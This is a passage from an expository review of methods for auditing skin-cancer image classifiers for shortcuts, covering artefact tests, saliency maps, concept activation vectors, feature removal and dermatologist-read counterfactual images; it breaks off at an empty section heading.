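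Artefacts other than patches can also have a measurable effect. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) describes earlier work in which adding a black frame to an image often shifted the prediction strongly.

### Seven artefacts and a failed correction

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues also investigated which artefacts could account for the erasure results. They annotated seven kinds of artefact by hand in the 2,594 ISIC images. In the table, a positive correlation means the artefact is more common with malignant lesions. The last column gives correlations in a training set that they later selected to strengthen most of these links.

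| Artefact | Correlation with malignancy | AUC of a network trained to detect it | Correlation in the selected training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.956 | 0.30 |
| Hair | −0.08 | 0.940 | −0.26 |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 0.934 | 0.12 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 0.853 | −0.18 |
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0.41 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.978 | 0.21 |
| Patches | −0.13 | 0.982 | −0.11 |

Networks could detect all seven artefacts well, but none was strongly linked to the diagnosis. Several weak cues might add up to a strong one. Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the main cause is differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. The strength of these links also depends on the choice of images. In the larger collection that Nauta and colleagues used, the correlation between patches and malignancy works out at about −0.30, more than twice as strong.

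The researchers then built what they call trap sets, in which an artefact that is associated with cancer in the training images is associated with benign lesions in the test images. A network that ignored artefacts should be unaffected. ResNet18, an ordinary network, had an AUC of 0.447, which is worse than chance. This shows that networks readily learn artefacts when the link with the diagnosis is strong, but not that they depend on the much weaker links in ordinary data.

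To correct the problem, the researchers tried Learning Not to Learn, a method that attaches a detector for each artefact to the network and reverses the detectors' training signal, which makes the network's features less useful for finding artefacts. The AUC of ResNet18 on the trap test rose only to 0.514, whereas averaging the background raised it to 0.624. The method helped a little on the Atlas, where the AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 on dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on clinical ones. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) points out that the study never tested the seven corrections separately, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

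Bissoto, Barata and colleagues later found a similar limit in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), which combined more robust training with the removal of artefacts from test images. Performance on outside data improved only where the artefacts resembled those in training. The models had apparently learned to ignore a known set of artefacts without making more use of clinical features.

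### Recent tests and cues without a name

Ink remains a problem in newer models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and ranked the visual concepts behind their judgements of malignancy. Two of the concepts were labelled "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) and "tattoo". The images that activated these concepts most showed blue and purple ink markings. The researchers then added dots of the same colours to skin images. An auditor who trusted the label "purpura" would have mistaken a shortcut for a medical feature.

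An auditor has to suspect an artefact before testing it by adding or removing it. Another approach is to screen the dataset's records for cues. *Data AUDIT* (2023) separately measures how much an attribute reveals about the diagnosis and how easily a network can detect it in the image, since a shortcut requires both. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) applied this idea to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 training images. The most likely sources of shortcuts were image height and width and the year, ahead of attributes such as age, sex and skin colour. Image dimensions have no medical meaning, but they may indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The analysis excluded every image with a missing attribute, and few ISIC images have a recorded skin type, so the low ranking of skin colour is weak evidence that it is harmless.

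Records cannot cover everything either. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can exploit imaging cues that are not obvious to people. Erasure can still reveal that the surroundings predict the diagnosis, even when nobody knows why. Testing on images from another clinic also helps, but only if those images don't share the same cues. In the 2019 experiment, the network trained on ISIC images with the large black box did just as well on the Atlas as on ISIC.

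## Testing whether a classifier uses asymmetry, border and colour

After ruling out rulers and ink, an auditor still has to find out what a classifier does use. If it relies heavily on the border, for example, it may do badly on dark skin, where the edge of a brown lesion is harder to see. Software can add or remove a ruler, but asymmetry, border and colour are harder to edit because they are properties of the lesion itself. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of these features in saliency maps and in classifiers' scores and internal values, or have trained new networks without those features.

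### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay showing which pixels most influenced a prediction. The usual method in skin cancer papers is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works out how much the logit would rise if the values in a feature map rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

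saliency at a position = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the first map's value at that position and w₁ is that map's weight. Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the total is 5 and the overlay is bright. Where their values are 1 and 4, the total is −2, which is set to 0, and the overlay is dark.

Grad-CAM needs no retraining, works with almost any convolutional network and takes little computing time. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 26 papers on explaining skin cancer classifiers used it, more than used any other image-based method. They also describe a comparison of five methods in which two dermatologists marked the areas they considered relevant to asymmetry, border and colour. The areas Grad-CAM highlighted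 overlapped most with the dermatologists' markings. Grad-CAM's maps therefore look sensible to a dermatologist, but the overlap is weak evidence that the classifier used the same features.

A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. If the map is bright at the edge of a lesion, where a dark brown network stops abruptly beside a blue-grey area, the classifier may have responded to the abrupt edge, the blue-grey colour or the texture of the network. The map could look the same in all three cases. The maps are also coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for the VGG-16 design that Nauta and colleagues used. Asymmetry has no single location, because it is a relation between the halves of a lesion. Of the twelve features that Reimers and colleagues tested, only coloured patches correspond to a region of the image.

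Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. This destroyed everything the network had learned, yet the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. On a skin image, such a map would outline the lesion and could easily convince an auditor that the network was assessing the border.

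Plain Grad-CAM passed this test, and its maps also changed when the researchers trained the network on shuffled labels. But neither passing nor failing these tests is decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes if the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Grad-CAM passed basic checks on melanoma classifiers, but judging by the maps, networks with the same AUC could reach their predictions in completely different ways.

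Explanations have a harder time revealing a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. Saliency maps, concept activation vectors (explained below) and a method that ranks training images by influence were all ineffective when the user did not know what the cue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also raised false alarms about cues the network did not use. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. If a saliency map highlights a ruler, an auditor has good reason to test the classifier with the ruler removed, but the absence of a highlighted ruler is only weak evidence that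 the classifier ignores it.

### Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis

Reimers and colleagues used a conditional dependence test instead of maps. They measured a feature such as asymmetry in thousands of images and checked whether the classifier's score still depended on it after accounting for the true diagnosis.

The auditor compares lesions with the same diagnosis because melanomas are more often asymmetric than nevi. Suppose a test set has 100 melanomas, 80 of them asymmetric, and 100 nevi, 20 of them asymmetric. A classifier that ignores asymmetry scores every melanoma 0.8 and every nevus 0.2. The asymmetric lesions average 0.68 and the symmetric ones 0.32, because more of the asymmetric ones are melanomas. Among the melanomas alone, there is no difference, since both kinds average 0.8. If asymmetric melanomas had instead averaged 0.85 and symmetric ones 0.60, the diagnosis could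 not explain the difference, and the auditor would suspect that the classifier uses asymmetry.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Software measures the feature in each image. For asymmetry, it mirrors the lesion's outline across axes at every whole degree and counts an axis as symmetrical if the halves overlap by more than 90%.
2. For each diagnosis, it subtracts the average feature value and the average score from the individual values.
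3. It calculates how much of the remaining variation in the score the feature can account for.
4. It shuffles the values a thousand times and repeats the calculation. The dependence counts as real if it exceeds 99% of the shuffled results.

This version of the test detects only straight-line relationships, so the researchers added two others that can detect curved ones. They concluded that a classifier used a feature if at least two of the three tests indicated that it did.

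They tested nine networks for melanoma, six for seborrhoeic keratosis, and one model with separate outputs for eight diagnoses. The table shows how many networks or outputs used each feature.

| Feature | Melanoma networks (of 9) | Seborrhoeic keratosis networks (of 6) | Outputs of the eight-diagnosis model (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
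| Number of dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The figures for dermoscopic structures come from the study's detailed results, where the counts are slightly lower than in its text. The nine melanoma networks use only three underlying designs, so their agreement on asymmetry and border is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

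The researchers also checked for false alarms by testing four features that should not matter, such as the lesion's angle and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigns to its outline. Only 2 of the 92 results were positive. Both were for the image's number in the ISIC archive, and they may not be false alarms, because images from the same clinic have consecutive numbers.

The study concludes that the classifiers use asymmetry and border but make little use of colour. That conclusion depends on how the software measured each feature. It measured the border as 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and lower for long or jagged shapes. The ABCD rule counts the segments where pigment stops abruptly, which this formula does not measure. For colour, the software counted how many of the rule's six colours appeared in the lesion, counting a colour as present if even one pixel matched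 it. A classifier could respond strongly to a large blue-grey area without its score depending on this count.

The software measured skin colour from a square of ten by ten pixels in the top left corner of each image, and left out images where that corner was black. The colour of these pixels depends on the lighting as well as the patient's skin, and the images came from HAM10000, where most of the skin is light. The 14 positive results therefore show that scores vary with the colour of the image's corner, but not that the classifiers treat dark-skinned patients differently.

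### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector lets an auditor test whether a classifier uses a feature that is easier to show in examples than to define with a formula, such as an atypical pigment network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

The auditor collects images that show the concept and others that do not, and runs them all through the classifier. At a chosen layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A linear model finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with the concept.

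The next step is to ask whether moving an image's point slightly in this direction would raise the logit for melanoma. The gradient, *g*, lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the layer, so the answer is

sensitivity = g · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of melanoma images for which the sensitivity is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers and the vector for an atypical network is (0.6, 0.8). For one melanoma the gradient is (2, −0.5), so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. For four other melanomas it is 1.1, 0.2, 0.06 and −0.2. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. Sensitivities of 1.1 and 0.06 count equally, so a high score means that the concept pushes most images towards melanoma, but doesn't measure how far.

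Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random comparison images. They accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, applied the method to a network from a successful entry in the 2017 ISIC competition. They took their concepts from two expert-annotated collections, Derm7pt (823 images of melanomas and nevi) and PH2 (200 images). As textbooks would predict, atypical networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil pushed the network towards melanoma, while typical networks and regular dots pushed it towards nevus. Asymmetry in both axes and three or more colours also pushed it towards melanoma.

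The evidence for asymmetry and colour is limited because it comes only from PH2, where 52 images were asymmetric in both axes and 39 had three or more colours. Many of the linear models trained on PH2 barely distinguished images with a concept from those without it, and the researchers dropped concepts with accuracy below 55%.

Another result suggests that the vectors may not isolate the features they are named after. Nearly all the concepts that pushed the network towards melanoma also pushed it towards seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The researchers point out that some of these structures occur in seborrhoeic keratoses, but the vectors might also have captured a general difference between ordinary moles and all other lesions.

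TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, explain why scores taken near the end of common networks are often exactly 0 or 1. Only an average and a linear step follow the last layers, so the gradient is the same for every image and the sensitivity is positive for all of them or none. A score of 1 there reflects a single comparison between two directions, but an auditor could easily read it as overwhelming evidence. When Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect known concepts, their version of TCAV identified the right concept for 11.

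### Removing colour, texture or shape

Researchers can also remove a feature from the images and train a network on what is left. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues did this for colour, texture and shape in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification* (2022). They scrambled all the pixels to leave only colour, turned images into sketches to remove colour, and reduced lesions to a filled outline to leave only shape. They removed shape by cutting images into patches, discarding those containing the lesion's edge and shuffling the rest. They trained ten networks on each kind of image.

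Networks that saw only colour lost the least accuracy. Texture was more useful than shape in ISIC images but less useful in Derm7pt. ISIC provided at least 28 times as many training images as Derm7pt, and the researchers suggest that networks may need a lot of data to learn fine textures.

Removing colour hurt performance less than these results would suggest, probably because texture and shape together can make up for its loss. Colour can therefore be the most informative single feature even though other features can largely replace it. Colour is a broader category here than in the ABCD rule. Scrambling an image preserves the colour of the background skin, the effects of lighting and the proportion of dark pixels, which indicates how much of the frame the lesion fills. A network trained on scrambled images could therefore pick up skin tone or the source clinic as well as the colours of the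 lesion.

Networks trained on ordinary images did badly when tested on images with only some of the features, which suggests that they rely on combinations. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, networks trained to tell ISIC melanomas from nevi classified lesions fairly well from colour, texture or shape alone, while those trained on Derm7pt did so only from colour. A feature can therefore be present in a network's internal values without much effect on its classifications.

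In photographs of everyday objects, networks tend to rely on texture, and many researchers try to make them rely more on shape. *Shape Prior is Not All You Need* (Chung, 2022) found that the preference for texture persists after fine-tuning, but that its strength depends on the dataset. For skin lesions, more emphasis on shape doesn't seem to help. When Lucieri and colleagues tried a training method that encourages reliance on shape, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.8% on the eight-diagnosis ISIC task and hardly changed on telling melanomas from nevi (88.5% before, 88.6% after).

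Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the clinical criteria from images one at a time. They trained two kinds of network on 46,379 ISIC images and tested them on other ISIC images and on 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, Italy. They altered the training and test images in the same way.

| What the networks received | EfficientNet, AUC on ISIC | ResNet, AUC on ISIC | EfficientNet, AUC in Modena | ResNet, AUC in Modena |
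|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.798 | 0.787 |
| Lesion made symmetrical | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| Border covered by a thick black line | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.790 | 0.756 |
| Greyscale | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.767 | 0.686 |
| Filled outline only | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Lesions scaled to the same size | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.810 | 0.766 |

No single criterion was indispensable on ISIC images. Removing asymmetry lowered performance more than any other change except reducing the lesion to its outline. But the researchers made lesions symmetrical by copying one quarter of the image over the other three, which also discarded most of the lesion. This drop in performance may reflect lost colours and structures as much as lost asymmetry.

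Colour mattered more on images from another hospital. Greyscale lowered the ResNet's AUC by only 0.015 on ISIC but by 0.101 in Modena, although the EfficientNet lost 0.031 there. An auditor who tested only on ISIC images could have concluded that colour was almost irrelevant to both networks. Greyscale keeps the differences between light and dark, so the networks could still learn from how pigment varied within a lesion.

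The outline results overstate the value of shape, because a filled outline also shows how much of the image the lesion fills. Bolelli and colleagues used this proportion alone as a score and got an AUC of 0.72 on ISIC and 0.70 in Modena. In Modena, the networks trained on outlines did no better than this area measurement. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (2020) also found little benefit from the outline. A network trained on masked images that preserved the lesion's shape did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful information.

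Bolelli and colleagues also attribute the erasure results of Bissoto and colleagues to lesion area. When they enlarged the smaller boxes to cover 70% of the image, box size alone gave an AUC of 0.62 on their own selection of ISIC images. Box size therefore probably explains only part of the earlier AUC of 0.71.

The removal experiments suggest that colour and texture contain more diagnostic information than the outline, at least in large collections. Reimers and colleagues seemed to find the reverse, but they tested the number of colours, not colour as a whole. Like the erasure tests, these experiments used retrained networks, so they don't show how much an ordinary classifier uses each feature. They also can't show whether the relative importance of colour, texture and shape is the same on dark skin, because dark skin is scarce in the ISIC images.

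### Features that occur together

Melanomas that grow unevenly tend to be asymmetric, have irregular borders and contain several colours. A test for an association with one of these features can easily pick up the effect of another, even when the diagnosis is held fixed.

Consider a classifier that uses only colour. It gives melanomas with many colours a score of 0.9 and those with few colours 0.6. The test set has 100 melanomas:

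| | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Many colours (score 0.9) | 40 | 10 |
| Few colours (score 0.6) | 10 | 40 |
| Average score | 0.84 | 0.66 |

All the lesions have the same diagnosis, but the asymmetric ones score 0.18 higher on average. An auditor using a conditional dependence test would therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier uses asymmetry. Comparing lesions with similar numbers of colours would correct the mistake, but only if the auditor had measured colour. If nearly all the asymmetric melanomas had many colours, there would also be too few asymmetric melanomas with few colours for a reliable comparison.

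Concept activation vectors have the same problem. If most of the asymmetric example images also contain several colours, the boundary between them and the other images will partly separate the groups by colour, and the asymmetry vector will partly point towards colour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that vectors for related concepts often point in similar directions. They suggest contrasting two concepts directly, which can show which one an image resembles more. An auditor can also choose examples that match on everything except the concept, if the collection is large enough.

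Measuring how a feature is associated with a classifier's output can give a quite different answer from changing the feature directly. Rahman and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the logits of six melanoma classifiers from the seven checklist features in real images. Blood vessels had the strongest association with the logit in all six. Regression structures had a negative association, although the checklist treats them as a sign of melanoma. When the researchers instead varied the features in computer-generated images, pigmentation had the largest average effect, regression structures had a positive effect, and blood vessels had a small effect. These results are not conclusive, because changing one feature in the generated images often changed others.

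## Generating altered images for dermatologists to compare

Most of the tests so far require the auditor to suspect a particular feature, such as a ruler or asymmetry. Counterfactual images allow a more open search. Software makes them by altering a real image until the classifier labels it differently, and the auditor compares the versions to find out what changed. If a classifier labels a mole benign, but labels it a melanoma once the software has darkened it and removed the hairs beside it, pigment and hair may both affect the score.

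In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues generated altered images for five classifiers and asked two dermatologists to describe the changes. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version later that year. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account that is more cautious about skin tone.

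### The five classifiers

| Classifier | What it is | Intended images | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic copy of a well-known 2017 network | Clinical and dermoscopic | ISIC, Fitzpatrick17k and others |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic network; a later version has European approval | Clinical | Five collections, partly unpublished |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Clinical | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Clinical | Unknown |
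| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of the 2020 ISIC competition | Dermoscopic | ISIC |

The developers of several other well-known classifiers declined to share their models. The 2020 SIIM-ISIC winner was public but too large to audit. It combines 90 networks and runs each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, so one score takes 720 runs. DeGrave and colleagues retrained three of the networks at a lower resolution, which cut this to 24 runs. The smaller version had an AUC of 0.966 on held-out parts of the training data, compared with 0.985 for the original. The SIIM-ISIC results come from this smaller version, and the original may behave differently.

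The researchers unzipped the phone apps' Android installation files, found the networks and rebuilt them in other software. They needed working copies because training the image generator requires knowing how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma network's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's, and the rebuilt SSCD network's outputs were identical to the original's.

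The copy of SSCD is less faithful to how people use the app. The app asks the user to draw a box around the lesion and stretches the contents into a square, whereas the researchers cropped a square from the centre of the image. Outputs from the two procedures had a correlation of 0.92. A tight box also leaves out much of the surrounding skin, so cues in that skin may matter less in the app than in the audit.

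DeGrave and colleagues first checked how well the classifiers separated melanomas from harmless lookalikes, namely nevi, seborrhoeic keratoses and dermatofibromas (small, firm lumps). They used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019, 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k and 282 from DDI. They plot and describe the AUCs but don't print the values. SIIM-ISIC did best on clinical images, although it was trained only on dermoscopic ones. ModelDerm, which was trained only on clinical images, did worst on dermoscopic ones. None of the five classifiers did satisfactorily on DDI, the only set known to share no images with any classifier's training data. At least one AUC in the comparison was below 0.5, so the scores that the audit explains were often wrong.

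### How the generator learns to change a score

The method comes from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, which describes how to alter an image gradually until a classifier's prediction reverses. A neural network called a generator receives a real image and a number from 0 to 9. The number represents a band of classifier scores, with 0 for scores below 0.1 and 9 for scores of 0.9 or more. The generator returns an altered image that the unchanged classifier should score in the middle of the chosen band.

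During training, an algorithm adjusts the generator to reduce the sum of three penalties:

loss = realism + target score + 3 × recovery

To make the generated images realistic, the researchers train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones. The penalty for a generated image gets smaller as the discriminator rates it closer to real.

The target-score penalty compares the classifier's score for the generated image, *s*, with the target, *t*:

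penalty = t × ln(t/s) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − s))

With a target of 0.95, this is 0 for a score of 0.95, about 0.5 for a score of 0.50 and about 2.2 for a score of 0.08.

The recovery penalty keeps the altered image close to the original. Suppose a mole scores 0.12, which is in band 1, and the generator makes a malignant version for band 9. The generator then receives this version with band 1 as the target, and the penalty is the pixel difference between the result and the original image. If the generator had replaced the mole with a typical melanoma, it would have little information for rebuilding the original. The penalty also applies when the generator receives the original image with its own band as the target and should leave it unchanged.

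The researchers chose the weight of 3 by eye. They lowered it from the original method's 100 until they could see differences between the most benign and most malignant versions of an image, while checking that both still resembled the original. A classifier's score can also respond to changes too small for people to see, but this procedure favours visible ones.

They also stopped giving the discriminator the band each image belonged to. In the original method, the discriminator compared a generated image for band 9 with real images that scored in band 9. If many of those real images contained a ruler, the generator could make its output more convincing by adding a ruler, even if the classifier ignored rulers. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that rulers affected the classifier's score. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of every score, so adding a ruler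 brings no such advantage.

DeGrave and colleagues tested this change with a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without dots, so it had no reason to respond to them, then added a dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The generator altered both the dot and the lesion when trained with the original discriminator, but left the dot alone when trained with the new one. This is good evidence that the change removes one source of false findings, although a dot in the corner is much easier to separate from a lesion than, say, a pigment network is from the colour of the pigment.

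The researchers trained ten generators, one for each pairing of a classifier with a dataset (ISIC or Fitzpatrick17k). Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the new one changed the same main attributes.

Each lesion had two generated versions, a benign one with a target score of 0.05 and a malignant one with a target score of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original lesion 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The lesion's pigment and the spots on the surrounding skin differed between the versions. Comparing two generated images is safer than comparing a generated image with a real one, because any blur or tint the generator adds to every image should appear in both.

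### What the dermatologists recorded

The researchers discarded pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then rejected images with visible flaws, such as marks resembling water droplets. A lesion stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical lesions, or 960 pairs in total. The filter makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it may leave out the lesions that are hardest to alter convincingly.

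Each dermatologist viewed the pairs side by side, in random order, without knowing which version was the malignant one or which classifier it came from. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma. Then they listed every attribute that differed and noted whether it appeared in only one image or was stronger in one. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one reader about 24 hours.

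For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The researchers and the dermatologists then grouped these descriptions, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became the same attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could pick from the resulting list or type in something new. The final list for dermoscopic images has more than 40 attributes. The researchers dropped the 4% of images that either dermatologist considered too flawed to assess, then counted how often each attribute was stronger in the benign version and how often in the malignant one.

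The table shows the scoring for hair, with invented counts for one classifier and 100 pairs.

| | More hair in the benign version | More hair in the malignant version |
|---|---|---|
| First dermatologist | 30 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Second dermatologist | 18 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Share of the 200 readings | 24% | 7% |

An attribute counts as predominant in one direction if its share in that direction is more than twice its share in the other. Hair's benign share of 24% is more than twice its malignant share of 7%, so hair counts as a benign attribute with a score of 24%. If the malignant share had been 12.5%, hair would have had no consistent direction. Under this rule, a slight difference in hair counts the same as its complete disappearance. The rule also has no minimum count, so a few readings can decide the direction of a rare attribute.

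### Changes to the lesion

The dermatologists noted differences both in the lesion and in the skin around it.

| Attribute | Version in which it was stronger | Differences between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant | Most frequent change for all five; direction reversed for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Found for all five on both kinds of image |
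| Atypical pigment network | Malignant | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, on dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant | Most prominent for SIIM-ISIC |
| Hair on the background skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images | Sometimes malignant in clinical images |
| Skin grooves or net-like skin texture | Benign | Mainly Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pinker background skin | Varies | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
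| Brown spots on the background skin | Varies | Direction depends on the classifier |
| Darker background skin | Malignant | Found for all five on clinical images; most prominent for SIIM-ISIC |

The lesion findings are mostly reassuring, because dermatologists look for the same features. For every classifier and both kinds of image, the dermatologists noted a difference in lesion darkness in most pairs. Rahman and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a different kind of generator. Increasing irregular pigmentation raised the melanoma score of all 21 classifiers they tested.

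On dermoscopic images, ModelDerm was the exception. Its benign predictions were associated with darker lesions, and it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance about which version of an image looked more like a melanoma. It had never been trained on dermoscopic images, so these results show the risk of using a classifier on the wrong kind of image more than they show how ModelDerm normally behaves. But it also agreed poorly with the dermatologists on clinical images, the kind it was built for.

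Scanoma agreed with dermatologists best on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. An auditor who judged the classifiers only by how sensible their criteria looked would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for accuracy.

The researchers also made three kinds of saliency map for SIIM-ISIC, including Grad-CAM. These sometimes indicated that the classifier may focus on the lesion, but nothing more. On the same images, the counterfactuals pointed to colours, redness, darkness and the blue-white veil. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that these attributes can overlap and appear as differences in texture and tone, which saliency maps do not capture well. The comparison was informal, but it fits the earlier findings on saliency maps.

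### Changes to the surrounding skin

The classifiers differed much more in their use of the background. Pinker skin lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of dermoscopic pairs. The tint often covered the whole image evenly, as a change in lighting or camera settings would. When the researchers tinted real images, the scores moved in the directions expected from the counterfactuals. A classifier whose score depends on tint could classify the same lesion differently when it is photographed with two different phones.

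Hair is harder to interpret. Roxana Daneshjou, the senior author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin, leading a classifier to associate the two. On dermoscopic images, however, hair was usually associated with benign verdicts. This matches the ISIC images that Bissoto and colleagues annotated, in which hair was slightly more common with benign lesions. Hair and skin grooves can also indicate where on the body a lesion is, and grooves can indicate the patient's age. Both location and age have some medical relevance.

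Whether brown spots count as a shortcut or a medical clue can change with new evidence. The 2023 preprint notes that spots may be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but that no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. The dissertation adds a later finding that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than benign nevi. A classifier that raises its score for spotted skin may therefore be using real information, though more about the patient's risk than about the lesion itself.

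The most important finding for an audit of skin tone bias is that darker background skin was associated with malignant predictions. It was the second most frequent change in clinical images. But the dermatologists used "darker background skin" to describe several different changes. In some pairs, only the skin at the edge of the lesion got darker, which effectively enlarged the lesion. In others, a shadow deepened. In the rest, the skin darkened more evenly, as it would in a photograph of a darker-skinned patient or an underexposed photograph of the same patient.

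The generator cannot separate skin tone from lighting, because both change the same pixels in similar ways. Darkening real images in three different ways gave conflicting results, so it did not show which of the two the classifiers respond to. Sensitivity to either would be a concern. DeGrave points out that camera makers often design for correct exposure of light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to exposure could perform worse on dark skin without responding to skin tone directly.

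If darker skin raises the score, classifiers should give more false alarms and miss fewer cancers on dark skin. The preprint, however, presents the finding as insight into how classifiers come to perform worse on dark skin. The direction of the effect fits the higher scores that Weir and colleagues found on dark skin for ADAE, the competition winner that SIIM-ISIC copies, though their sample was very small.

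It does not fit DeepDerm. Darker background skin was one of the most frequent changes in DeepDerm's malignant counterfactuals for clinical images, yet on DDI the classifier flagged fewer lesions on dark skin, both benign and malignant. Photographs of dark-skinned patients probably differ from artificially darkened ones in ways that affect DeepDerm's output, such as the contrast between lesion and skin or the kinds of lesion they show. The counterfactuals therefore do not explain why DeepDerm missed cancers. The dissertation is more cautious than the preprint, describing several ways bias might arise and calling for further studies to confirm them.

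### Explaining individual errors

Counterfactuals can also suggest why a classifier got a particular lesion wrong. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign. In the altered version that it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler but had more colours, there was more redness, and the surrounding skin had less hair. A dermatologist would not expect a paler lesion to be more suspicious, so the classifier seems to have wrongly treated paler pigment as a sign of malignancy.

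Scanoma made the opposite mistake with a harmless lesion, flagging it as malignant. The benign version had a paler lesion and a more prominent net-like texture on the surrounding skin. The fainter texture in the original had apparently contributed to the false alarm, although this feature has no established connection with melanoma. Another of Scanoma's false alarms looked more reasonable. The lesion had dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team would also have ordered a biopsy.

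Such explanations depend on how people read the images. In the preprint, the researchers compared the extra redness in the ModelDerm example to the "strawberry pattern" of actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth. The dissertation drops that comparison and says only that the redness does not match the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas. The preprint also describes the background texture in Scanoma's error as skin grooves or a net-like pattern, while the dissertation mentions only a net-like pattern. Because the same team described the same images differently, an explanation of a single error is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

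### Limits of counting changes

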